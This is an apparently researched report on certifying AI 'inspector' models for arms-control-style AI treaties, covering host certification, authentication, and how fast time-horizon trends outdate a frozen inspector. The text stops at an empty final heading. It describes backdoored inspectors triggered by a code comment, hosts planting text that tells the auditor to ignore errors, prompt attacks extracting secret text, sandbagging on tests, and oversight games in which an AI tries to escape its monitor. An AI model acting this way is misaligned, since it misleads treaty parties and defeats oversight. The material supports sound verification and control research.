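# Certifying AI inspector models for international agreements: how long it takes and how soon they go out of date

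## What an agreed inspector model is and what certifying it means

An inspector model is an AI model that rival parties agree to use to examine one another's confidential AI work. It reads secret material, such as source code, training data or a model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine how it behaves). It then releases only a short verdict, in a form the parties agreed on beforehand. The party being inspected is called the host and wants to protect its secrets, while the party relying on the inspection is called the monitor and wants a true verdict. In a treaty between two powers, each side would usually be both host and monitor.

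The idea is part of research on how states could check that others are keeping to an agreement on AI, such as a limit on the size of training runs or a ban on certain uses. It is still only a proposal, and no treaty uses an inspector model.

Governments that distrust each other need time to satisfy themselves about a piece of equipment. They would have to freeze an inspector model before testing it, because they cannot test a model that keeps changing. AI developers would go on improving the systems it has to inspect during the testing, so the model could be out of date by the time it is first used.

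### Why a model rather than people or ordinary software

States and companies have good reasons to hide their AI work. According to Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, states fear exposing weaknesses in their industrial and military systems, and companies fear losing the insights that keep them ahead. Human inspectors increase these risks because they take in whatever is around them and can recall it later. Engineers can instead write a program that keeps and transmits only what the job requires, and every party can read all of its code before it runs. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic have demonstrated this approach with code that the parties could inspect and then run on private data from several organisations.

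Ordinary programs can do only some of the checks. Simple software can tell whether a deployed model is on a list of approved models, because that question has an exact answer. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), separates that kind of lookup from the judgement calls of whether to approve a new model and whether a model's outputs are evidence of forbidden use. Keyword matching can fail badly on those judgements, especially when someone is trying to get round it. Cryptography has a similar limit. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party prove a statement without revealing anything else, but the statement has to be mathematically precise. *Agentic Witnessing* (Rowstron, 2026) gives the claim that a body of code implements the algorithm described in a paper as an example of a statement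 that is not precise enough.

A language model can attempt such questions because it can read code and prose and judge what they mean. But it lacks the transparency that was Harack's best argument for using software instead of people, because nobody can read seven billion weights and work out what the model will do in every case. Most of the difficulty of certifying an inspector model comes from this lack of transparency.

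### From an "evaluations bot" to working prototypes

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how one country could test a rival's AI model. A proper test may require repeated experiments and fine-tuning (further training on new examples), with direct access to the weights. Few governments would let a foreign official do that. Scher and Thiergart suggest that the two sides might instead jointly build an "evaluations bot" that both trust to carry out the procedure. They treat the bot as one example of AI that does a large amount of work on sensitive data and outputs only a non-sensitive result.

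They rate the feasibility of this as medium and give it 1–4 years, or between late 2025 and late 2028 if counted from November 2024. The estimate is rough and assumes strong political will. They also warn that models capable enough for a given task may not be trustworthy, and that they would need better resistance to jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model break its own rules.

*Trusted Machine Learning Models Unlock Private Inference* (Shumailov, Ramage and colleagues at Google, 2025) proposes what such a system has to contain. It describes a "trusted capable model environment", in which a model takes the place of a trusted third party. Its toy example is the millionaires' problem, in which two people want to know who is richer without either disclosing their wealth. They agree on a model, a prompt, the permitted inputs (a pair of 32-bit integers) and the permitted outputs (only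 the words "first" and "second"), and the model then compares their fortunes.

This is safe only if the model keeps no memory of what it has read, the parties fix and can verify what information flows in and out, and the model is both trustworthy and good enough at the task. Shumailov and colleagues considered all three conditions only partly achievable when they wrote. They picture an extreme version in which engineers build an open model into hardware, check the hardware against its blueprints with radiography, put it in a Faraday cage (a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals) and switch it off to clear its state.

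In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, Duddu and He (2026) present what they describe as the first implementation of the idea. They ran three open-weight models, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, inside trusted execution environments on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. A trusted execution environment is a protected region of a chip that outside software cannot read or alter, and that can sign a statement of what code it is running.

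Secure hardware was not enough, because a model can reveal secrets in its answers. In a test where users put questions to a private document, hostile prompts drew out protected text in 57% of outputs from one model and 100% from the other two. Duddu and He then trained the models to resist such attacks and added a separate model to check and rewrite outputs, which cut the rate to about 1%. These changes also lowered general accuracy in that test by up to 5.3 percentage points. On a different task, finding what several private lists have in common, one model's score dropped from 0.78 to 0.64 on a scale of 0 to 1. A change that the host insists on for secrecy can therefore leave the monitor with a worse inspector. The tests also used small models on reading exercises, which are very different from a treaty inspection, and the threat model excludes side-channel attacks, which exploit leaks through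 physical traces such as the hardware's power draw.

Cankaya's working paper describes a complete treaty system that includes the inspector. Devices on the host's network cables record a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. The monitor later picks random samples, and the host must feed the original data for them into an isolated auditing environment, preferably inside the host's own data centre. Software there re-runs the computation to confirm the record, and "inspector agents" judge whether the computation broke the rules.

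The design runs the same inspection on several parties' hardware, so it doesn't need a chip that both sides trust. Cankaya considers mutual trust in complex chips nearly hopeless. Researchers have hidden sabotage in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, which leaves no added circuitry to find, and nuclear arms control researchers spent three decades on mutually trusted electronics without getting beyond extremely simple chips. Harack is a little more hopeful about commercial secure hardware, at least for work of low or medium sensitivity, but would not rely on it against the United States or China. Either way, the parties have to approve both the inspector model and its enclosure, meaning the hardware and software it runs on and the physical security around it.

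### One inspection from start to finish

Agentic Witnessing is the easiest of these systems to follow through a whole inspection. Rowstron, at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, gives it three roles. The host (the "prover" in the paper) holds the secret files. The monitor (the "verifier") sends questions. Between them sits an auditor, a language model agent inside a trusted execution environment, which sees the files and can answer only true, false, unsure or error. An audit runs like this:

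1. The host issues a signed ticket that caps the number of questions, at 40 in Rowstron's example, and the number of file requests the auditor may make for each question, at 50. The hardware signs a statement of what code the auditor is running, so that each side can confirm it is dealing with the expected program.
2. The host computes a hash of every file. A hash is a short string calculated from data in such a way that, for practical purposes, any change to the data gives a different string. If the host alters a file during the audit, the hash no longer matches and the audit stops.
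3. The monitor's own AI agent breaks a broad question, such as whether the code does what a paper describes, into narrow ones.
4. The auditor lists, searches and reads files until it can answer. A filter blocks everything except the four permitted words, so the monitor never receives a reason.
5. The host and the auditor both sign a running record of their exchanges. The monitor gets a signed certificate for each answer. The full log, with the auditor's reasoning, is encrypted so that only the host can open it.

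The cap on questions sets an upper limit on how much the answers can leak. An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits of information, so 40 answers carry at most 80 bits. Even a monitor that uses every question to extract secrets cannot get a 256-bit encryption key out of one session, let alone a model's weights. Four sessions could in principle be enough for the key, so a treaty would also need a cap across inspections. The limit does not cover the auditor's response time, which might also leak information. Rowstron suggests a constant response time as a remedy but did not implement it.

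Rowstron tried the system on 21 public code repositories belonging to computer science papers, treating the code as if it were secret. The audits checked whether the code implements the paper, whether it produced the paper's results, whether it is complete and tested, how polished it is, and whether its cryptography is correct. Each audit took about 20 to 85 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for the language model. Seven audits needed more than 40 questions each. The longest used 54, which would allow 108 bits of information at two bits per question.

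The system did well at judging whether code matched a paper. With the correct paper, it gave the expected "yes" in 37 of 42 cases, and the five exceptions looked right to Rowstron on inspection. With a wrong paper, picked at random, it answered "no" all 42 times. Its answers on completeness, polish and cryptography are less reassuring. Those questions concern only the code, so swapping the paper should not have changed the answers, but 18 of the 63 (29%) changed. Rowstron puts the figure at under 20%, which is correct as a share of all 105 answers. The changed answers seemed borderline to Rowstron, which is somewhat reassuring, but borderline cases are the ones rival governments would dispute.

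As a control, Rowstron gave Gemini CLI, a Google coding tool, the same questions and full access to the code, but did not check every verdict by hand. Gemini CLI disagreed with 11 of the audit's 105 answers. In one repository, it found source files that were empty skeletons. The audit had correctly concluded that this code did not implement the paper, but had then called the code complete. Both systems used a Gemini model, so their agreement on the other answers is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks.

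The secrecy of the set-up was largely simulated. The test machine's processor lacked the necessary security features, so Rowstron emulated the secure hardware, and the auditor sent what it read to Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a commercial model running remotely. No government would allow that with its most sensitive AI code. Rowstron calls using a remote model a significant compromise, but accepts it because small local models perform worse. Duddu and He's work provides evidence of secrecy on real hardware, but with much smaller models than the remote one that supplies the evidence of good judgement.

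Two further problems would be worse between states than between companies. The first is that a host could plant text in its files telling the auditor to ignore errors. Rowstron concedes that the auditor cannot avoid reading such text and relies on deterrence, since the host must plant it before the audit begins and the signed record preserves it. The second is that no court could realistically force a great power to open that record, though a court might order a company to do so.

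The other problem is whether the host should see the questions in advance. Rowstron notes that the host could have the right to approve each one beforehand, which would suit its security officers. Harack explains that a monitor might refuse to share them because a host that knows the tests can prepare for them, and because a test about biological weapons may itself contain dangerous knowledge.

### Host certification and authentication

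Nuclear arms control engineers have long dealt with the same conflict, usually over radiation detectors. Brotz's *Trusting Embedded Hardware and Software in Treaty Verification Systems*, a paper from the US nuclear weapons laboratory Sandia, divides the job between the parties. The host checks that the equipment is safe to use in its facilities and will reveal no information beyond what the agreement allows. Engineers in the field call this certification. The longer name, host certification, distinguishes it from certification in the wide sense, the whole process by which all parties come to accept an inspector model for use. The monitor authenticates the equipment, which means confirming that it gives correct and complete data and that nobody has altered it to give a false impression of compliance.

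For both checks, the equipment must have all the agreed functions and no others. If the list of requirements is specific and complete, any function not on it is forbidden.

A language model cannot satisfy the second half of that rule literally. A model that can review training code can also write poems or help plan a cyberattack, and no test could list everything it is able to do. The practical answer is to let the enclosure enforce the rule, by permitting four words of output, no outside connection and no memory between sessions. This goes a long way for the host, which could assume the inspector is hostile and still limit what its answers give away to 80 bits a session. (Cankaya is stricter, and warns that even a few leaked bits could matter when the auditing equipment handles weights and customer data.)

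The filter does much less for the monitor, because it passes a wrong "true" as easily as a correct one. For example, someone could give the inspector a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on, so that it answers "true" whenever the code contains a certain comment. Its output would still meet every restriction, but the verdict would be worthless. Authentication therefore has to examine how the model behaves, which makes it the harder of the two checks.

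The model's origin also matters. Brotz treats equipment as belonging to whichever party last had sole control of it, even if that party bought it from an ordinary shop. By that standard a model belongs to whoever trained it, since that developer could have planted something in it. Publishing the weights does not change this. It lets both sides test the model freely, but it also gives the host a copy to attack in private. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models make it efficient to search offline for inputs that fool the model.

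### Matching a hash and judging behaviour

Brotz describes two ways of checking equipment. In an exact comparison, the inspector compares the item with a trusted copy, either bit by bit or by comparing their hashes, and the item fails if even one bit differs. In a functional comparison, used when no trusted copy exists yet, the inspector analyses what the item does and compares that with the list of agreed functions. An item that passes can then serve as the trusted copy for later exact comparisons.

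Checking that a model is an exact copy is easy. Duddu and He's system hashed each model's weights once, at start-up, which took about a minute, and signed the result so that any party could compare it with the expected hash. A match shows that the weights haven't changed since the parties recorded them, but not that they deserved trust at that time. A model that already had a backdoor when it was recorded will still match every time. Shumailov and colleagues' design assumes that somebody has already vetted the model and found it free of known vulnerabilities and backdoors, which would be most of the work in a treaty.

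Vetting a model is a functional comparison, and Brotz expects functional comparisons to leave some doubt even when the item passes. With ordinary equipment, engineers can keep that doubt small by checking each stage of development against the one before. They compare the circuit diagram with the requirements, the board layout with the diagram, and the compiled program with its source code. Model weights have no source code to check them against, because a long computation produces them from training data. The parties therefore have to compare the finished model directly with the requirements, which Brotz allows but expects to be more difficult and less certain. Scher and Thiergart discuss re-running parts of the training to confirm how a developer trained a model. This could partly fill the gap by linking the weights to known code and data, though the parties would still have to examine the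 data.

This doubt can be quantified. Brotz proposes scoring any functional comparison on how often it passes sound equipment and how often it catches deliberately altered equipment, and recommends blind tests in which one organisation checks another's work. For an inspector model, one team could plant backdoors in some copies while another tried to identify them. A high catch rate would be much stronger evidence than an assurance, although it would only cover the kinds of backdoor the first team had thought of.

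### Freeze date, certification lag and recertification

A matching hash and a set of test results both refer to one exact set of weights. If a developer retrains the model or adjusts it even slightly, the hash changes and the old results no longer strictly apply. Testing can therefore begin only after the freeze date, the day the weights are fixed. The certification lag is the time from the freeze date to the first authorised inspection. It includes the time needed for host certification, for authentication, and for whatever the governments need to settle between themselves. Meanwhile, the frontier keeps advancing. The frontier means the most capable AI systems that exist at a given time, including those that developers have not released.

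A frozen model keeps its abilities, but its work gets harder. It will encounter methods that appeared after its training and code written by stronger systems, and more capable AI may try to deceive it. Cankaya leaves open whether the progress that makes monitored systems more capable will also make inspectors more resistant to attack. Even if it does, only newer inspectors will benefit.

The parties will eventually need a successor model, which has its own freeze date and must also be certified. Certifying the successor is called recertification, and the recertification interval is the time between the first use of one certified model and the first use of the next. Suppose the parties freeze a model on 1 January 2027, start using it on 1 January 2028 and replace it on 1 July 2029. The certification lag is 12 months and the recertification interval is 18 months, so the model is 30 months old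 when it is replaced. In general, an inspector model's age at replacement is its certification lag plus the recertification interval.

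## Measuring how fast the frontier moves away from a frozen model

An inspector model stops improving on its freeze date, so how far it falls behind during testing depends on how fast the frontier moves. The best-known way to measure that speed uses the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in March 2025. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes successfully 50% of the time, measured in the hours a skilled person would need. The doubling time is how long the frontier's time horizon takes to double.

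### From timed tasks to a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt self-contained tasks with clear criteria for success. It takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, or uses an estimate if there is no reliable human time. An AI model with suitable tools then attempts each task several times, and METR scores each attempt as pass or fail. Human time works as a measure because it strongly predicts whether a model will succeed at a task, as METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) reported.

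METR next fits an S-shaped curve to each model's results. A technical note by METR (2026) gives the formula, which simplifies to:

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's predicted chance of success on a task that takes a person t hours, h is its time horizon (the task length at which p is one half), and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with h = 12 hours and β = 0.6 has a predicted success rate of 50% on a 12-hour task, 80% on a task of about 1.2 hours, and 30% on a 48-hour task. That is close to the curve METR fitted to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

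A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean a model can reliably do 12-hour jobs unsupervised. It also doesn't mean the model works for 12 hours, since models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. No government would accept an inspector that was right half the time, but METR finds that horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at very similar rates, so the doubling time is still informative when the required success rate is higher.

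### From seven months to 3.6

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) used 170 tasks and found that the frontier's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At the time, the best models had a horizon of about an hour.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) updated the estimate with 228 tasks. The long-run doubling time stayed at 196 days, which METR rounds up to seven months, but it was shorter for more recent models, at 131 days for those released since 2023 (confidence interval 107 to 161 days) and 89 days for those released since 2024. The old tasks had given 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks and re-measuring the models shortened both estimates by about a fifth.

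*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, gives the latest doubling time for time horizons, about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. The update also adds much longer tasks, because METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable on the old set. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models reach horizons of up to 27 hours.

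A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is longer than the 89 days METR estimated for models since 2024. The two figures come from different tasks, so the difference may mean little. But the comparison suggests that most of the drop from a seven-month doubling time had happened by 2024 or 2025, and that the time horizon data show no clear sign of a further speed-up during 2026.

The horizons are much less certain than their steady growth suggests. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that most of the human times in the new set are estimates. The previous set had the same weakness, since people had been timed on only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. According to METR's technical note, about 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The choice of tasks matters even more, and often leaves a model's horizon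 uncertain by a factor of two in either direction. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours around the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6.

Models do worse on work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its staff score the designs. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the staff found none of the designs useful, and that models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are improving, though. Faisal notes that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on the design task, whereas a year earlier METR had rated every model clearly below the bar.

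### Signs of acceleration at Anthropic

A single doubling time assumes a steady pace, but METR has separate evidence that the pace has risen at Anthropic, a leading AI company. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. They tracked Anthropic's scores on the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one number.

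Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's finding that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3.

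Outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The evaluators disclose that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence they found most informative, saying it could help competitors. They also say that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations.

Even the published graph can be read in more than one way. In *dprkay's Shortform*, LessWrong user dprkay (2026) redrew it and found that the data also fit quite well with a single jump when Anthropic's larger Mythos model arrived, followed by progress at 1.63 times the old rate. This matters for certification because a jump puts every frozen model further behind once, by the same amount, while a faster rate adds to the gap every month.

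METR guesses that AI itself causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace could rise further as the models improve. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that this could compound very quickly, although Cotra, who works at METR, had not seen the redacted evidence. But Cotra also reasons that faster research uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace.

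The 1.9-fold speed-up is a different comparison from the fall in doubling time from 7 to 3.6 months, although that is also a factor of 1.9. METR measured Anthropic's speed-up against a period that began in March 2024, when time horizons were already doubling much faster than every seven months.

### Why acceleration costs a slow certifier more

If a candidate model is at the frontier on its freeze date, its gap to the frontier at first use, in doublings, is the certification lag divided by the doubling time. Each month of testing adds 0.14 doublings if the doubling time is seven months and 0.28 if it is 3.6 months, so the longer the process, the more the gap depends on which doubling time is right. The table shows the gap in doublings, with the frontier's time horizon as a multiple of the inspector's in brackets.

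| Certification lag | Gap if the doubling time is 7 months | Gap if the doubling time is 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.4 doublings (1.3 times) | 0.8 doublings (1.8 times) |
| 12 months | 1.7 doublings (3.3 times) | 3.3 doublings (10 times) |
| 24 months | 3.4 doublings (11 times) | 6.7 doublings (about 100 times) |

With a three-month lag, the faster pace costs less than half a doubling. With a 24-month lag it costs more than three.

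A slow certifier also has to forecast further ahead. Suppose two governments had frozen a leading model in March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, and finished certifying it in November 2026. Using the seven-month doubling time published that March, they would have expected the frontier to reach about seven hours, but it had reached as much as 27. Those two readings imply a doubling time of 4.2 months rather than 3.6, but they come from different sets of tasks, so the comparison is rough. With a three-month process, the governments could have measured the frontier again for each new candidate and corrected their plans several times over the same period.

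### Objections to the trend

Ramez Naam, an author and investor, thinks the time horizon greatly overstates what AI can do in real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), he compares horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data OpenAI and Google have published on their own in-house AI use. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's in-house horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal summarizes the in-house horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google.

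According to Naam, critics reply that Epoch's index may be a poor basis for estimating time horizons, that Anthropic may be far ahead of the two companies with published data, and that some of the in-house tasks may have been impossible. Another reply, specific to certification, is that a constant error does not affect the doubling time. If every measured horizon is 33 times too long, the true horizon still doubles whenever the measured one does.

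Naam also claims that OpenAI's in-house horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations predict. This claim is harder to dismiss because it concerns the rate of growth, but a few months at one company is a short record. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though with very different horizons, and accepts that its tasks are cleaner than most real work. The in-house data are a better argument against inferring an inspector's ability directly from its time horizon than against the extrapolations. A host's sprawling private code is probably more like everyday work at OpenAI than like a self-contained test, so a 27-hour horizon is poor evidence that a model can carry out a 27-hour inspection.

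Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to the idea of measuring how much AI has improved. No measure of AI capability has equal units like those of the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same amount of extra heat. If capability were proportional to hours of time horizon, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, from about five hours to 12, would be bigger than all the progress before it. Epoch's index has the same weakness, because the distances between models depend on an assumed curve linking ability to test scores. Since people design benchmarks to tell current models apart, Lewis suspects that the acceleration both measures show from 2024 could be a shared artefact of the tests.

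Lewis accepts that the measures usually put models in the right order, and for some purposes that is enough. If an inspector performs like the best models of 14 months ago, that remains true on any scale that keeps the same order, so the parties can always say how many months it is behind the frontier. But they cannot tell from the order alone how much harder its job has become over those 14 months. They would have to test that directly by having older models inspect the work of newer ones.

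It is less clear whether progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures. The best fit was a separate trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. These models improved two to three times as fast as earlier ones. The fourth measure, built from a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. Epoch AI warns that the three measures that showed acceleration concentrate on programming and mathematics, where models are easiest to train because computers can check the answers. Progress in inspection may not have accelerated as much.

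METR's human times could also be wrong. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) redid the analysis to allow for failed human attempts and uncertainty in the recorded times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which compares a different set of human baselines with METR's, similarly expects the choice of baseline to affect horizons more than doubling times.

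That is more convenient for a certifier, who needs the ratio between the frontier's horizon and the inspector's. An error that multiplies both by the same factor cancels out. ErnestScribbler describes one bias that would not cancel and that no one can test with public data. METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest people, whose quick times would make long tasks look shorter than they are. The true doubling time would then be shorter than the published one.

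### Release intervals and unreleased models

A doubling time describes a smooth curve, but the frontier moves in steps as developers finish new models. Epoch AI's table of record-setting models shows seven successive records among models without the reasoning technique between 13 May 2024 and 27 February 2025, at intervals of 22 to 96 days and 48 days on average. The pace has not obviously slowed since. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 after two and a half months, with more than twice the measured horizon. Between 19 December 2025 and 8 May 2026, METR added eight new models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to its chart, and it named others on its page that it had not yet measured.

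So a one-year certification would probably span several releases from each leading developer. Some releases also advance much further than others. By one estimate, quoted in a discussion on Todd's newsletter, Mythos made about six months of progress on Anthropic's index in 2.2 months, though another view in the same discussion is that it was on trend. A jump that large could leave a leading candidate half a year behind within weeks of being frozen.

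Charts of public models also miss part of the frontier, because developers use their newest models internally before releasing them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that including Anthropic's unreleased models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9. Data from public models alone could still be explained by a single jump at Mythos, with no lasting change of pace.

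The lead of unreleased models over public ones is mostly secret. dprkay noticed that two of the unreleased models in METR's graph share dates with public ones and score 1.6 to 1.7 points higher, or about three weeks of progress at the recent rate. That looks like a lower bound, because the pairs may be versions of the same underlying model, in which case the difference is little evidence about a new generation still in training. At the 3.6-month doubling pace, a three-week lead is about 0.2 doublings, while a six-month lead would be 1.7. If the parties chose a public model as their candidate, it would already be behind by the size of the lead before any testing began.

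### Two doubling times, and what they leave out

Any estimate of how quickly an inspector model goes out of date should use at least two doubling times. The best recent measurement is 3.6 months. The average from 2019 to 2025, seven months, can represent a future in which progress slows, either by itself or because governments and companies decide to slow it. The doubling time could also fall outside this range, since the Anthropic findings allow for one below 3.6 months and Naam's data allow for one above seven months on messy real-world work.

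Neither figure directly measures skill at inspection. METR's tasks have clear instructions and checkable answers, and nobody is trying to deceive the model. An inspector has to judge without an answer key whether unfamiliar code breaks a rule, and the code's author may have made it look innocent. METR's score also counts every failure alike, whereas an inspector's false accusations and missed violations harm different parties. An inspector may not need to match the systems it examines, because checking work can be much easier than producing it. The judgement tasks in METR's November update are somewhat closer to inspection, but there are too few of them to show how fast models are improving at that kind of work.

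## How far behind an inspector can fall and still do its job

The tolerable gap is the number of doublings an inspector can be behind the frontier and still do a given task reliably enough. A gap of three doublings would ruin some inspections but barely affect others, so the tolerable gap depends on the task, as well as on how much error the parties can accept.

How much error is acceptable depends partly on deterrence. Cankaya assumes that a government that cheats would want to stay hidden, so it will not cheat if the chance of detection multiplied by the loss from exposure is greater than the expected gain. If the loss would be five times the gain, any detection chance above 20% is enough to deter it.

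The parties can also raise the chance of detection by checking more samples. If a share p of the host's computations break the rules, and a perfect inspector checks n of them at random, its chance of catching at least one violation is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. When 1% break the rules, 300 samples give a 95% chance. An inspector that misses half of the violations it checks needs about 600 samples for the same chance. But doubling the samples also doubles the false accusations. The calculation also assumes that the inspector's mistakes are independent, which is wrong if the host has found a disguise the inspector misses and can use it every time.

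### Four tasks, from the slowest to age to the fastest

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two questions about work that a host has declared: whether the host produced its models and outputs in the way it claims, and whether its models, data and code have the properties the rules require. An inspector can answer the first largely by comparison, but the second often takes judgement, which is where the age of the inspector model matters.

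The methods for checking a deployed model against an approved list hardly go out of date. Software can compare hashes, or re-run a sample of the host's work on the approved model and compare the results. *DiFR* (2025) describes a re-run in which both sides use the same random seed, the number that fixes a model's otherwise random choices of words. More than 98% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) then match exactly. A more capable model is no harder to match, because the software doesn't have to understand the output. New chips and model designs will require changes to the software, but it is ordinary code that people can read and test.

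An inspector's ability to tell training from inference (running a finished model) goes out of date slowly. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?* reports that training a language model produces a distinctive pattern in a chip's power use over time. The experiment used one chip in a controlled setting, which is very different from a data centre whose owner wants to disguise a training run. A check like this goes out of date when hardware or training methods change. For example, reinforcement learning spends much of its time generating text, so it can look like inference. Training isn't harder to recognise just because the model is more capable, although a more capable model could help a host design a disguise.

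An inspector's ability to judge whether code does what the host declared goes out of date faster. Rowstron's auditor was good at matching code to papers, but the code was public research software whose developers had no reason to deceive it. A treaty inspector would read much larger programs, some written by stronger models using methods newer than its training data. Baker and colleagues list a related problem, detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, as unsolved.

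An inspector goes out of date fastest at judging whether a new model is dangerous, because the models it examines are at the frontier. It has to find out the most the new model can do, including things no model could do on the freeze date. The new model may also recognise a test and deliberately underperform. Deterrence is also less useful here, because an honest developer can misjudge its own model.

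### Experiments with weaker overseers

Nobody has measured a tolerable gap in doublings, but researchers have often set weaker models to oversee stronger ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, did this most systematically. They call the overseer the Guard and its opponent the Houdini, and paired models of different strengths in four games:

- In Mafia, five villagers (Guards) talk and vote to identify one secret killer (the Houdini).
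- In Debate, two Houdinis argue for opposite answers to a question and a Guard decides who is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a Houdini alters a working program so that it still passes its usual tests but fails on one input of the Houdini's choosing. The Guard reads the program without its comments and judges five times whether it has a backdoor, and the majority counts.
- In Wargames, a Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from its developer and a Guard plays the system monitoring it. Another model narrates and decides who won.

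Engels and colleagues measured each model's general ability by its Elo score on Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two models' answers. A model 400 points behind another should win about 9% of these comparisons. At that gap, they estimate that oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. A Guard that guesses in Debate is right half the time, so the Debate figure is little better than chance.

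Those estimates are generous in one way, since they allow each trusted model to vet a slightly stronger one that then takes over as overseer. A single frozen inspector checking frontier models directly could do no better under the same assumptions. The estimates are also extrapolations to a 400-point gap, since the 14 models in the study spanned only 274 points.

Guards did much better in Backdoor Code, within the tested range. Even the strongest Houdinis didn't significantly exceed a 50% success rate against the weakest Guards. Stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, not because the working ones were harder to spot. Guards, however, improved very little with general ability. Backdoor Code is the game most like code inspection, so its results suggest that an inspector can fall moderately behind and still do its job, but also that hosts will gain more from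 AI progress than inspectors will. In the other three games, general ability helped Guards more than Houdinis.

Tests with newer models also give mixed results. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming or logic problems and a weaker judge decided whether each solution was correct. Adding a critic, also played by the strong model, which could agree or disagree with the solution, raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points in three of the five pairings and made no significant difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked its claims instead of summarising them.

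One of these pairings can be linked to time horizons. Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6, whose horizon is about 1.3 doublings longer. Working alone, Opus 4.5 solved 29% of the logic puzzles and Opus 4.6 solved 61%. Opus 4.5's score as a judge rose by 15.7 points when it had a critic's help. So with a gap of little more than one doubling, a judge without a critic already missed a lot that it could have caught, at least on logic puzzles.

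Using several copies of an old inspector may not make up for its age. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Opus 4.5 debate little-known facts about science and technology. The debates raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79%, though that fall could be due to chance. Panels of three to seven AI judges did not significantly improve group accuracy. When all the judges on a panel were copies of one model, a correct minority switched to the majority's answer more often than a mistaken minority did. The pattern reversed in mixed panels, which is a reason to combine different models if the parties want a panel at all.

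The best procedure may also change as an inspector falls behind. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a method in which two advisers settle their differences step by step. The weakest judge did 6.3% better with this method than with debate, but two stronger judges did about 3% worse. An inspector that has fallen far behind the frontier might therefore need a new procedure, which the parties would also have to approve.

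METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes preliminary tests in which models with longer time horizons were better at both monitoring and evading monitors. METR hoped to work out how much weaker a monitor can safely be than the model it watches. This is close to the gap an inspector could tolerate, but METR had no figure for it.

### What the games leave out of a treaty inspection

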